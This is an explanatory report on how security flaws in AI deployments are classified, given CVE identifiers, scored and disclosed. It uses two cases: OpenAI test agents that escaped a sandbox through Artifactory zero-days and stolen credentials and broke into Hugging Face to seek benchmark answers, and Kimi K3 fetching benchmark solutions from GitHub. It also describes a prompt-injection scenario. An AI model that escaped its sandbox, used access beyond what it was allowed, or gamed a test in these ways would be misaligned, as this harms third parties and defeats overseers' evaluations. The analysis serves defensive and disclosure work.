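# Classifying and Disclosing Vulnerabilities in Open-Weight AI Deployments

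## How security findings are classified and disclosed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run, whatever the licence terms. To use the model, an operator loads the weights into an inference server, which is software such as Ollama, vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp's server that holds the model in memory and replies to requests. The operator also chooses the settings and connects the machine to a network. A deployment is the whole running system, including the weights, software, settings and machine.

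A reported security problem may come from any part of a deployment or from the test that found it, and its source determines who needs to act. If the inference server has a defect, its maintainers need to release a patch and every operator needs to install it. If an operator has exposed a server to the internet without a password, a patch won't help, and only that operator can fix the problem. If the test itself produced the finding, a public warning will lead people to search their systems for a vulnerability that isn't there.

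### Where a fault can lie

| Place | A typical fault | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model obeys instructions that its developer trained it to refuse | The developer, by training a new version; operators must then replace the copies they already hold |
| Model file | The file that carries the weights also carries code, which runs when someone loads it | The file's publisher; the platform that hosts it can take it down |
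| Inference server | A programming error lets a crafted request read memory or run commands | The maintainers write the fix and operators install it |
| Operator's settings | The server accepts requests from anyone on the internet | The operator |
| Hosting platform | An intruder gets into a site such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models | The company that runs the platform |
| Test setup | An isolated test environment (a sandbox) has a route to the internet that its builders did not intend | The people who built the test |

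The rows in the table can overlap. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to delete files, a model reads the page and issues the command, and the software around the model carries it out with administrator rights. The developer could train the model to resist such instructions, the software's maintainers could add a confirmation step, and the operator could have withheld the rights. The three parties may well disagree about who was responsible for preventing the problem.

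### The labels

A vulnerability is a defect in a product that lets someone break the product's security and that its maintainer can fix.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainer did not know about, or had no fix for, when someone found or used it. The name refers to the number of days the maintainer has had to prepare. Some analysts reserve the term for flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed. Others apply it to any previously unreported security bug, exploited or not. The loosest usage can include candidate bugs that no maintainer has confirmed. Because usage varies this much, a count of zero-days means little unless the reader knows which definition it is based on.

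Strictly, a flaw stops being a zero-day once the maintainer knows of it, though many people keep using the term until a fix is released. After the release, the flaw can still be exploited on any machine whose operator has not installed the update. It is then called a known but unpatched flaw, or an "n-day" in security slang, and the operator can fix it by updating.

A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting that the operator chose or left in place and can correct without a patch. An insecure default is an unsafe setting that the product ships with. If a server accepts outside connections only after the operator edits a settings file, the operator has misconfigured it. If it accepts them as soon as it is installed, responsibility is less clear, because the operator can blame the installation program and the maintainer can cite a warning in the manual. The Common Weakness Enumeration, the security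 industry's catalogue of types of defect, has an entry for unsafe defaults that an administrator should change. CIRCL's *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists 404 vulnerability records that cite this entry.

A test artifact is a result produced by the test setup rather than by a defect in the product or an ability of the model. For example, a model may "break out" of a sandbox through a connection somebody left open, or a scanner may flag a test payload, a harmless file made to check whether the scanner works. The label is descriptive, with no formal standing. A test artifact provides little evidence about the product under test, but it can still reveal a real fault, such as an unintended way out of a sandbox, which the sandbox's builders need to fix.

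### How a flaw gets a CVE

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-82329. It lets maintainers, operators and journalists be sure they mean the same flaw. Organisations that may issue these identifiers are called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Many are companies that cover their own products, and others are open-source projects, research groups, bug bounty firms or national response teams. All CNAs work under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The current version took effect on 25 August 2026 and does not apply retroactively, so earlier identifiers stand as issued.

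Someone who wants an identifier asks the CNA whose scope fits best, usually the product's supplier, which has a right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within a further 72 hours. If the flaw is not yet public and the CNA denies that it is a vulnerability, the requester must use a dispute procedure. CNAs should issue identifiers whether or not a fix exists. They may not decide a request solely on the type of technology, and the rule lists artificial intelligence as an example.

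The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Behaviour with no security impact should not qualify. If a supplier finds a vulnerability in its own product, other CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should accept that finding, but no equivalent rule covers a supplier's denial. Two problems should get separate identifiers if a maintainer could fix them independently, and a single identifier if the CNA cannot tell. Products that share the same faulty code share one identifier. Someone who announces many new flaws may therefore receive fewer CVE identifiers than the number of crashes they found.

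Several exclusions bear on AI deployments:

- General-purpose malicious code is not a vulnerability, though a CNA may treat a product that someone has altered to make it malicious as having one.
- Getting past an inherently imperfect detector should not count unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. That matters for the scanners that check model files.
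- Flaws that someone planted for teaching or research must not receive identifiers.
- Products that were never publicly available should not receive them either, so a hole in a laboratory's private test sandbox will normally have no CVE however serious it is.

These last two exclusions keep many test artifacts out of the CVE catalogue, although the CVE Program has no category by that name.

Settings are harder to classify, and the August revision expanded the guidance on them. CNAs should treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, particularly where the resulting behaviour is surprising or poorly documented, or where the default allows direct exploitation. They may decline where the default is consistently well documented and widely known. They should not count a well-documented change from the default by an authorised user as a vulnerability. If a supplier changes a default to address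 a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that there was one. Some defaults meet the conditions for both assigning a CVE and declining to. For example, an open port may be well documented and widely known but still give an attacker direct access. The CVE Program warns that such determinations may draw more disputes than others.

A recent advisory from JFrog is a clear example, although the product is not an AI model. JFrog sells Artifactory, a server on which companies store and distribute software packages, and is the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. On 28 August 2026 it published CVE-2026-82329, an authentication weakness that "under default configuration" may let anyone who can reach the server over the network become its administrator. JFrog rated the flaw critical and classified it as improper authentication, so the reference to defaults identifies who is exposed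 and does not blame customers. JFrog had already secured the copies it hosts. Customers who run their own had to upgrade, or add a secret key to a settings file until they could.

Anyone who disagrees with a determination, an assignment or the wording of a CVE record may dispute it. A CNA that marks a record as disputed must attach a "disputed" tag and an explanation, and members of the CVE Program who display the record must show both. The record stays published, and the tag means only that somebody contests the claim. A CNA that concludes no vulnerability exists can separately reject the record. The best-known disputed record in this field concerns Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over many machines. CNAs that cannot reach a clear decision should lean towards assigning an identifier, so that people have a shared name for the issue under dispute. A CVE is therefore decent evidence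 that an authorised body saw something worth naming, but it does not show that the maintainer agrees.

### What a severity score leaves out

Most advisories also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. The base score, the one people usually quote, combines how easy an attack is with how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ease depends partly on whether the attack works over a network, whether it needs an account, and whether a user has to click on something. Under version 3.1, still widely used alongside the newer 4.0, a flaw that lets anyone on the network take over a server without an account or any help from a user typically scores 9.8. If the attacker must already be on the same machine but nothing else changes, the score falls to 8.4.

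The CVSS base score does not account for how many deployments exist, whether anyone is attacking them, or what data they hold. CVSS has optional metrics for some of these factors, but published scores often omit them. Under version 3.1, scorers also assume that the product is in the vulnerable configuration, so a flaw that requires a setting used by one operator in a thousand can score as high as one that affects everybody. This is a serious omission for deployments whose security depends heavily on settings. The score is also not evidence that a finding is real, since a scorer can correctly calculate a 9.8 for a bug that does not exist.

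### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. The finder first sends the maintainer a private report with the affected version, the settings in use and enough detail to repeat the result. The maintainer then tries to reproduce it, ideally on a clean copy of a supported version. This step should filter out misconfigurations and test artifacts, because those results disappear without the finder's settings or test equipment.

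If the maintainers can reproduce the flaw, they write a fix and check which versions it affects. They, or another CNA, also reserve a CVE identifier. The maintainers then prepare an advisory for operators that lists the affected versions, the version to install and what to do if they cannot upgrade yet. Ideally, the fix, advisory and CVE record come out together. After a CNA discloses an identifier, the CVE Program gives it 72 hours to publish the record, which must cite at least one other public source. The finder may publish a technical account at the same time, or some weeks later to give operators time to install the update.

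Finders set deadlines because a maintainer could otherwise leave a report unaddressed indefinitely. The most common deadline is 90 days, popularized by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software. Under its policy, the maintainer has 90 days to produce a fix. If the fix arrives in time, users get about 30 more days to install it. The deadline drops to 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University uses a 45-day deadline. These deadlines are conventions, and the CVE Program prescribes no disclosure policy of its own, though it lists an embargo period among the usual elements of one and requires CNAs to publish their disclosure policies.

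This process assumes that a maintainer can release a fix and that users can install it. When several vendors share a flaw, they may have to agree on a disclosure date, as happened with vLLM and related projects. A maintainer also cannot patch weights that other people have already copied. Problematic model behaviour has separate reporting schemes, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents one designed to accept reports of all kinds of flaws.

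### Reporting duties in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability that they become aware of in their products. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The duty therefore does not cover a zero-day that a researcher merely finds in good faith and reports privately.

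The manufacturer has 24 hours from becoming aware of the flaw to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification describing the flaw and any measures users can take. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. Each notification goes simultaneously to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents, such as an intruder inserting malicious code into the channel for security updates, but the final report is then due within a month of the second notification. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. The EU allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

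These deadlines can require notification before a fix exists, which can undermine the secrecy that coordinated disclosure depends on. The national team that receives a notification normally passes it on to its counterparts without delay, but it may delay doing so on security grounds, including when a coordinated disclosure is in progress. The European Commission adopted detailed terms for such delays on 11 December 2025.

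The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's summary, adds that under Commission guidance of July 2026 the duty continues after a product's support period ends, and that a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting deadline. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a government information page, says "all entities" must report, which is too broad because Article 14 addresses manufacturers.

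The European Union regulates open-source software more lightly. Its rules cover products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Developers who publish open-source software without monetising it do not have manufacturers' duties, and neither do volunteers who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for. Hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it. An intermediate category, open-source stewards, covers foundations and other legal persons that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development, but it faces no administrative fines. These duties have not begun either. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 11 December 2027 as the start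 of stewards' reporting.

A company that sells a product with an open-source inference server inside it has reporting duties now, and a foundation that looks after the server may have some from the end of 2027. The status of weights is less clear. The European Union defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. A model whose licence restricts what people may do with it would also probably not qualify as free and open-source software, because the definition requires the rights to use, modify and redistribute it freely.

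### Four questions for every case

1. Is the defect in a product or in its setup? The plainest check is to install the product afresh, leave the settings alone and try again. An insecure default will pass this check as readily as a programming error, and then the documentation and the maintainer's own response have to settle the matter.

2. Did the maintainer know? The dates of the first report, the fix and the first use by an attacker separate a zero-day from a known flaw that an operator had not patched.

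3. Does the finding hold outside the test? Someone other than the finder should get the same result on a version that people really run, with its ordinary protections switched on and no planted weaknesses.

4. Who must act? There may be more than one answer, as when a maintainer has to write a patch and thousands of operators have to install it. If nobody can name a product or a setting whose repair would end the problem, "vulnerability" is probably the wrong word, even where the behaviour deserves a report.

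## Zero-days and exposed credentials in the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models left their isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's package server, and went to Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Neither model is open-weight. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

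OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on 21 July, that the models had combined "stolen credentials and zero-day vulnerabilities". Its later technical report separates the faults more carefully, and several of them are not zero-days.

### What the agents found and used

OpenAI's agents, models that work through a task on their own with software tools, found several flaws in Artifactory that JFrog did not know about. They used some of them before any fix existed, which makes those flaws zero-days in the strict sense. Because Artifactory is proprietary, only JFrog could write the patches, and every customer that runs its own copy then had to install them.

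OpenAI had given many of its test workloads the same Artifactory login so that agents could fetch software packages. The agents used the login in ways OpenAI had not planned, but "without exploiting a vulnerability", according to the company. OpenAI corrected this misconfiguration on 5 and 6 July by withdrawing the login from new workloads. No CVE applies, and other Artifactory customers have no patch to install.

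OpenAI and JFrog describe the login differently. OpenAI's chronology mentions "reader credentials", while JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a company blog post, refers to "an upload credential left behind". If a login meant for fetching packages could also write files, OpenAI had given it more permissions than it needed. The login also made the zero-days easier to use, because most of the flaws JFrog published in July require some kind of account.

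On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset, all with permission to write to their owners' accounts. OpenAI also says that agents used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the incident. An exposed token can't be patched, so its owner has to revoke it, though a hosting platform can help by searching for such tokens and cancelling them. Agents later stole other credentials from Hugging Face's own servers. Hugging Face had to replace those, and it had already replaced two when OpenAI got in touch on 20 July.

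**Dataset processing.** Hugging Face's servers open the datasets that users upload, for example to show their first rows. Agents uploaded datasets designed to make those servers disclose secrets and, later, run commands. OpenAI describes three weaknesses, and responsibility is different for each:

- HDF5, a file format for scientific data, lets a dataset keep its raw values in a separate file. That is a documented feature, and it becomes dangerous when a server opens a stranger's file that points to something private. The fault lies mainly in leaving the feature on for untrusted uploads.
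- fsspec, a Python library for reading files from many kinds of storage, evaluated an expression in uploaded metadata without confining it to a sandbox. The library's maintainers could say that such metadata should come only from trusted sources. Its users could answer that a description of data should never be able to run a command. Either side could have prevented the problem.
- Another HDF5 file made a server return a piece of memory it should not have read. This looks like an ordinary programming error in the code that parses the format, so the library's maintainers are the likeliest people to have something to fix.

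For Hugging Face, all three were unknown flaws in its own service that it had to fix whatever the libraries' maintainers decided. Whether the public libraries themselves have vulnerabilities is less clear. OpenAI's account of the intrusion gives no upstream CVE for any of the three, though one may have been assigned later. The case for a CVE is strongest for the memory error. Without one, other companies that open uploaded datasets with the same libraries have no identifier to look up. There is a similar dispute over model files that run code when loaded.

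Two smaller findings fall under other labels. On 19 July, agents exploited CVE-2026-53362, a publicly known Linux kernel flaw, on an unpatched machine that OpenAI needed to update. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. Agents also broke into a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put on the internet without a login. Modal confirmed that its platform and the isolation between customers had held, so the customer was responsible for the fix.

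The Artifactory flaws do not depend on OpenAI's test setup. OpenAI says it worked with JFrog to reproduce them, and JFrog changed the product that all its customers use. The models' behaviour depends more on the test. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers, and 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, which gave the agents a reason to look for other routes. In preliminary experiments with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. OpenAI made that measurement itself, after the incident, but the breach is still much better evidence about Artifactory than about how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves for a paying customer. The later finding about the open-weight model Kimi K3 depended instead on a misconfigured sandbox.

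### From private report to public name

The companies' accounts and JFrog's advisories give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory |
| 26 June | Agents use another Artifactory flaw to gain administrator rights |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the administrator-rights flaw to JFrog |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a separate unknown flaw |
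| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach with its own tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its account without naming Artifactory |
| 27 July | JFrog releases version 7.161.15, publishes 13 CVEs and names Artifactory in its blog post |
| 28 July | OpenAI names Artifactory |

The report of 6 July concerned the flaw from June, not the one behind the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again the next day by another route. OpenAI does not say when it reported the later flaw. It probably did so between 19 July, when it noticed the suspicious activity, and 21 July, when it said it had told the vendor. JFrog reserved an identifier for one of the flaws on 23 July, according to MITRE's *Potential path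 traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-65921. The fix therefore took about a week, close to the deadline that Project Zero sets for flaws already under attack.

JFrog says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but doesn't specify which event. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents first got out through Artifactory on 26 May, two months before the fixed release, and an internal team noticed forbidden internet access around then. The two-day figure can only be right if the count starts much later than 26 May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

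For six days, OpenAI described the product only as third-party software that acts as "a proxy and cache for package registries". Withholding the name gave customers little protection from attackers, since few products fit that description. Artifactory customers could have restricted access to their servers or searched their logs without waiting for a patch, but nobody had told them they had a reason to. The delay was probably still justified, because customers had a fixed version to install when the name came out.

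The companies' continued silence on some details is harder to defend. The article *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted that neither company had confirmed which of the published CVEs the agents had used, and that JFrog had not disclosed what access an attacker would need. A customer with a long list of patches could not tell which flaws had already worked in a real attack. The official records did not help either. CISA, the United States cybersecurity agency, marked exploitation of CVE-2026-65921 as "none" within an hour of publication. That quick first assessment could hardly account for events inside OpenAI's test environment.

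The European Union's reporting duty began too late to cover these flaws. Even if it had been in force, it might not have applied, because a company's own test agents do not obviously qualify as a "malicious actor".

### Eight, nine or thirteen CVEs

JFrog's advisories list 13 Artifactory CVEs dated 27 July. Version 7.161.15 is among the releases that fix nine of them. JFrog had fixed the other four in earlier releases but only then gave them public identifiers, so customers on recent versions already had those fixes.

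ToolsLib (2026), relaying the news site BleepingComputer, counts eight CVEs that were fixed in 7.161.15 and credited to OpenAI. The release also fixed a ninth, whose official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-65922*, credits Uri Katz of the security company Oligo. The two common figures, eight and nine, are therefore both correct, since eight covers only the flaws credited to OpenAI.

OpenAI has more than eight credits in total. *Before the Hugging Face Breach* also lists an OpenAI credit for CVE-2026-65618, one of the four flaws with earlier fixes. Lutra Security's *Private Release Bundle versions may be disclosed under specific configurations* (2026) reproduces another record, which appeared on 12 August and credits Khai Tran of OpenAI. JFrog's advisory page doesn't name the finders of the 2026 flaws, so readers have to check the credits in the individual CVE records.

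Those credits list Matthew Bryant of OpenAI as the finder of CVE-2026-65921, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-65923* (2026) lists Tran as the finder of another flaw. But OpenAI says its models identified the flaws, some during the incident and others in the review that followed. A credit to OpenAI is therefore not evidence that an agent used the flaw to escape.

Descriptions are a better guide, but they don't identify every flaw. CVE-2026-65616, a faulty check that lets an ordinary user obtain an administrator's token, closely matches the flaw that OpenAI describes from June. CVE-2026-65617, a weakness in how Artifactory handles packages, matches one that agents used on 13 July to run code on OpenAI's own Artifactory server. The flaw used to reach the internet is harder to identify. OpenAI describes it as server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests on their behalf.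 JFrog published four CVEs of that type on 27 July and two more on 25 August, and OpenAI does not single one out.

The companies also disagreed about whether there was one zero-day or several. OpenAI's update of 28 July mentions one previously unknown flaw that gave the models internet access, plus others found in review. JFrog's post refers to "vulnerabilities" that could provide such access. OpenAI's technical report also uses the plural, so the single flaw in the earlier statement was probably a simplification.

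Other organisations have made claims about the flaws that OpenAI's and JFrog's statements do not support. The Stack, a technology news site, identified CVE-2026-66384 as the critical flaw that the agents used to escape. OpenAI says the agents' use of this flaw did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. JFrog rates it medium and did not include it in the July advisories. On 31 July, NCSC-NL, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, cited OpenAI's statement when it wrote that an OpenAI model had exploited the flaws in its advisory as zero-days to reach the internet. OpenAI had said this of only one flaw, but the Dutch advisory also lists the one credited to Oligo.

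JFrog's advisory page lists 43 CVEs published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with eight in all of 2024. More people and models were looking for flaws in Artifactory after July, which is a more likely explanation for the increase than a sudden decline in the software's quality.

### When a setting decides the severity

JFrog rated eight of the 13 flaws from July high, five medium and none critical. But according to ToolsLib, JFrog warned in the release notes for 7.161.15 that several flaws could be combined into a critical attack if the customer had switched on Anonymous Access, which lets people use the server without an account. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against it in production.

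The warning makes sense because the account requirement lowers the score. CVE-2026-65921 scores 8.8 on the assumption that the attacker has a low-level account. Without that requirement, the CVSS formula gives 9.8, which is critical. *CVE-2026-65924 Detail*, an entry in the United States' National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that requires an account to exploit unless the repository allows anonymous access, in which case anyone who can reach the server can exploit it. Dropping the account requirement would raise that flaw's score from 6.5 (medium) to 7.5 (high). Anonymous access will not have this effect on every flaw, because an anonymous visitor may still lack a particular permission.

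CVSS also scores each flaw separately. Suppose one flaw lets an outsider act as a limited user, and another turns a limited user into an administrator. Each may rate below critical, but an attacker who uses both can take control of the server.

JFrog has to repair the flaws, but operators who have enabled anonymous access can reduce the danger immediately by disabling it. JFrog recommended this workaround for CVE-2024-6915 two years earlier. However, CVE-2026-42018, published on 12 August, concerns older versions of Artifactory that could issue an anonymous user's token even with anonymous access disabled. An attacker who already has a login doesn't need anonymous access either. OpenAI's agents had a login, and so does anyone who finds a company's leaked build credentials. Having anonymous access off by default therefore mainly helps customers whose accounts are all controlled by people they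 can trust.

An attacker needs neither an account nor an unusual setting to exploit CVE-2026-82329, the authentication flaw that JFrog published on 28 August. The Stack reports a score of 9.8. The flaw affected versions of the 7.161 series up to 7.161.19, so customers who had installed the July release were still exposed and had to upgrade again.

Attackers took about four days to start using the flaw. The Stack reports that watchTowr, a security company, saw attacks from 1 September on its honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attackers. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) also records the addition. On this evidence, the flaw was no longer a zero-day when the attacks began, because outsiders had already compared the patched code with the old and somebody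 had published a working demonstration. Nobody has said publicly who found the flaw. JFrog credited no one, and The Stack notes that OpenAI's technical report does not mention it.

How urgently an operator needed to address the July flaws depended on who had accounts and whether anonymous access was on. For CVE-2026-82329, it depended only on the version and on who could reach the server over the network.

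JFrog has since started requiring customers who run their own servers to log in to get new versions, according to its *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*. For its 26 October 2026 release, the company withheld the CVE numbers of several high-severity flaws to protect customers who had not yet upgraded. These measures make it harder for outsiders to compare old and new code, but they leave customers with less information for deciding how quickly to act.

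On 5 September, JFrog also disabled remote plugin installation by default "for security hardening". OpenAI's agents had installed plugins in June after gaining administrator rights. An administrator's ability to add plugins is a feature, and JFrog attached no CVE to the change.

### Scanner matches and "not affected" statements

Artifactory contains many third-party components, and new CVEs in them appear all the time. A typical vulnerability scanner compares each component's name and version with a database of known flaws. A match shows that the component is present, but not that an attacker can reach the faulty code through Artifactory.

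JFrog's *Artifactory Fixed Security Vulnerabilities* includes a long list of CVEs that, according to the company, do not affect the product. The more informative entries give reasons that somebody could check:

- CVE-2025-22874: Artifactory never calls the vulnerable function.
- CVE-2023-39332, rated critical: the flaw requires an experimental option that JFrog's platform does not use.
- CVE-2024-54677: the flaw requires a system property that is off by default, and JFrog leaves it off.
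- CVE-2020-1712: the affected code is present only in the Docker image, the package of surrounding software in which JFrog ships Artifactory.

The entry for CVE-2024-54677 is accurate only while operators leave the property unchanged. An upgrade may also be unnecessary for security but still be the only way to stop the scanner from flagging the vulnerability. JFrog says that Artifactory does not use the algorithm at fault in CVE-2026-5598, also rated critical, and lists the version that will resolve the scanner match as "TBD".

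A supplier's list of flaws that do not affect its product deserves some scepticism, because the supplier is judging its own product. For many entries, JFrog writes little more than that the flaw "only affects golang", the Go programming language, which does not explain why Artifactory's own Go code is safe. For CVE-2026-29145, JFrog argues that the rating should be medium rather than critical, but gives no reason for thinking the product unaffected. CVE-2021-38561 is on both of JFrog's lists, as a flaw that affected Artifactory and as one that did not. Different versions or components may explain this, but a customer would have to ask. Suppliers can publish these statements in a machine-readable format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which requires an explanation for each "not affected" claim.

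Advisories can also create false matches. The machine-readable part of the Dutch advisory of 31 July lists Artifactory as affected but gives a wildcard instead of a version range, so software that relied on that field alone would flag a fully patched server.

Scanners that look up CVE numbers will also miss real flaws that have no CVE. JFrog lists several in Artifactory, including a critical one that let malformed requests run under another user's identity.

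## Kimi K3 and the misconfigured test sandbox

On 6 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI explained the Hugging Face breach, the American start-up Frontier Security reported that another model, Kimi K3, had reached the internet from a cybersecurity test. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July. During the test, the model connected to GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's files and read the solutions. It used a connection that the sandbox allowed, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed a zero-day in Artifactory to get online.

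Frontier had built the test with Inspect, free evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI told WIRED magazine that Frontier's claims were "inaccurate and irresponsible". Frontier and AISI disagree about who was responsible for the open connection. Neither claims that Kimi K3 broke through a working barrier, so the result is best described as a test artifact.

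### What Frontier found

The benchmark used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a player investigates or attacks a practice system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The model worked from a command line inside the sandbox and scored by submitting the right flag.

*A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Frontier's report on the test. Kimi K3 used ordinary commands to examine its network connection and found that it could reach GitHub, although the sandbox blocked most other websites. It then copied the benchmark's public repository into the sandbox and opened the solution. Frontier wrote that the model "didn't solve the task natively at all".

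The opening was in an allowlist, a list of sites that a machine may contact. This one was for package maintenance, so it included PyPI, the main source of Python packages, and the servers of Debian, a version of Linux. It also included GitHub, which is understandable because a lot of software comes from there. But an allowlist that works by site name can't allow software packages while blocking an answer key on the same site.

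Some reports describe a much wider opening. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, the sandbox blocked only incoming traffic and let the model send any request out. Paganini's account is more reliable on this point because it quotes Frontier directly. The difference also matters for working out where the network rule came from.

Frontier blamed a misconfiguration and stated that Kimi K3 had not used a zero-day. The model also did not break into anyone else's system, since any visitor to GitHub can get the same public files.

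None of the coverage mentions a private report to AISI or Moonshot before Frontier published. There was no fix to wait for, so publishing immediately probably put nobody in danger. But Frontier's announcement also reflected on AISI's software. If Frontier had sent AISI the configuration first, the two could probably have worked out where the rule came from before the headlines appeared.

### What the evidence supports

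Frontier's report combines a claim about the network, a claim about the score and a claim about the model.

**The network rule was too loose.** The evidence for this is strong, because Kimi K3 could not have downloaded the repository without a working connection, and Frontier had expected the test to prevent outside access. Frontier wanted to see what the model could do unaided. The same rule might have been suitable for a test that allowed web research.

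The score is invalid for every task in which the model read the solution before submitting the flag. A pass on such a task shows that the model can find and open a file, which is not what the benchmark is meant to measure. The coverage does not give the number of affected tasks, so nobody outside Frontier can calculate a corrected score. *Kimi K3 против песочницы* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, adds that Frontier rates Kimi K3 highly on its own security tests. The GitHub download doesn't invalidate those results, but Frontier should check whether it ran those tests with the same allowlist.

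**The model took a shortcut it was not meant to take.** Frontier's account also supports this. The company calls the behaviour "specification gaming", which means achieving the measured goal in a way that the people who set it did not intend. It is less clear that Kimi K3 disobeyed anyone. Antipov reports that the researchers had not asked it to look for answers online, but that is different from telling it not to. A person given a practical exercise and a working internet connection might well look things up. The evidence that the model ignores limits would be much stronger if it had downloaded the answers despite instructions prohibiting outside help.

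Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, told WIRED that Kimi K3's use of the loophole suggested it did not have the same "internal guardrails" as other models. He also told Bloomberg that the lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model", a remark The Next Web repeated in *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

The claim that Kimi K3 differs from other models needs a comparison, and none of the coverage describes one. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports that Frontier's researchers think other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut. If so, any capable model should be expected to take it, and Kimi K3's doing so is little evidence that it is unusual. AISI had also said in July that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*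 (2026). Kimi K3 may still cheat more often than its rivals, but a report of a single episode can't show that.

The recent incidents at American companies are a poor basis for comparison. They involved different tests, and the models were either unreleased or running with reduced safeguards, whereas Frontier tested the public version of Kimi K3. Unlike some of those models, Kimi K3 did not attack outside systems, but that isn't good evidence of restraint, because it found what it needed on a public page and had no reason to go further.

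Singer's remark about hacking has better evidence behind it. NIST, the United States standards agency, has published an evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, in which Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits. But refusing to help with attacks and refusing to copy answers are separate behaviours, and a developer could train a model to do one without the other.

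To test Frontier's claim, researchers could give several models the same tasks with the same route to GitHub, run each model many times, and count how often it fetched the solutions. They could then repeat the runs with an explicit ban on outside help. If Kimi K3 fetched the solutions far more often than the others under the ban, Frontier would have good evidence that it is less restrained. If all the models stopped, the original instructions would be the more likely explanation. The software around the model needs to stay the same throughout, because OpenAI's experiments with Codex suggested that it can affect the behaviour.

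### The dispute over the default

Frontier told reporters that it had not intentionally enabled internet access. AISI replied that users are responsible for configuring Inspect and that it has published detailed guidance on how to do so. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives a stronger version of Frontier's position, that the company used what it understood to be the default for this type of evaluation. That article deserves caution because it appeared on Forkast, a site that describes its reporters as "minds", and a language model probably wrote it.

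UK AISI's documentation, *Sandboxing*, supports most of what AISI told WIRED. Inspect's built-in sandbox uses Docker, a common program that runs software in isolated compartments called containers. A text file called a Compose file describes each container and its network. Testers can choose other sandbox providers, including Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the rules on its own Kubernetes installation in *sandbox network isolation*.

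| Setup | Internet access from inside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Docker, with the Compose file that Inspect generates | None |
| Docker, with the tester's own Compose file, including the line that turns the network off | None |
| Docker, with the tester's own Compose file, without that line | Outbound access |
| METR's Kubernetes installation, with no network setting | None, unless another service in the same task grants it |
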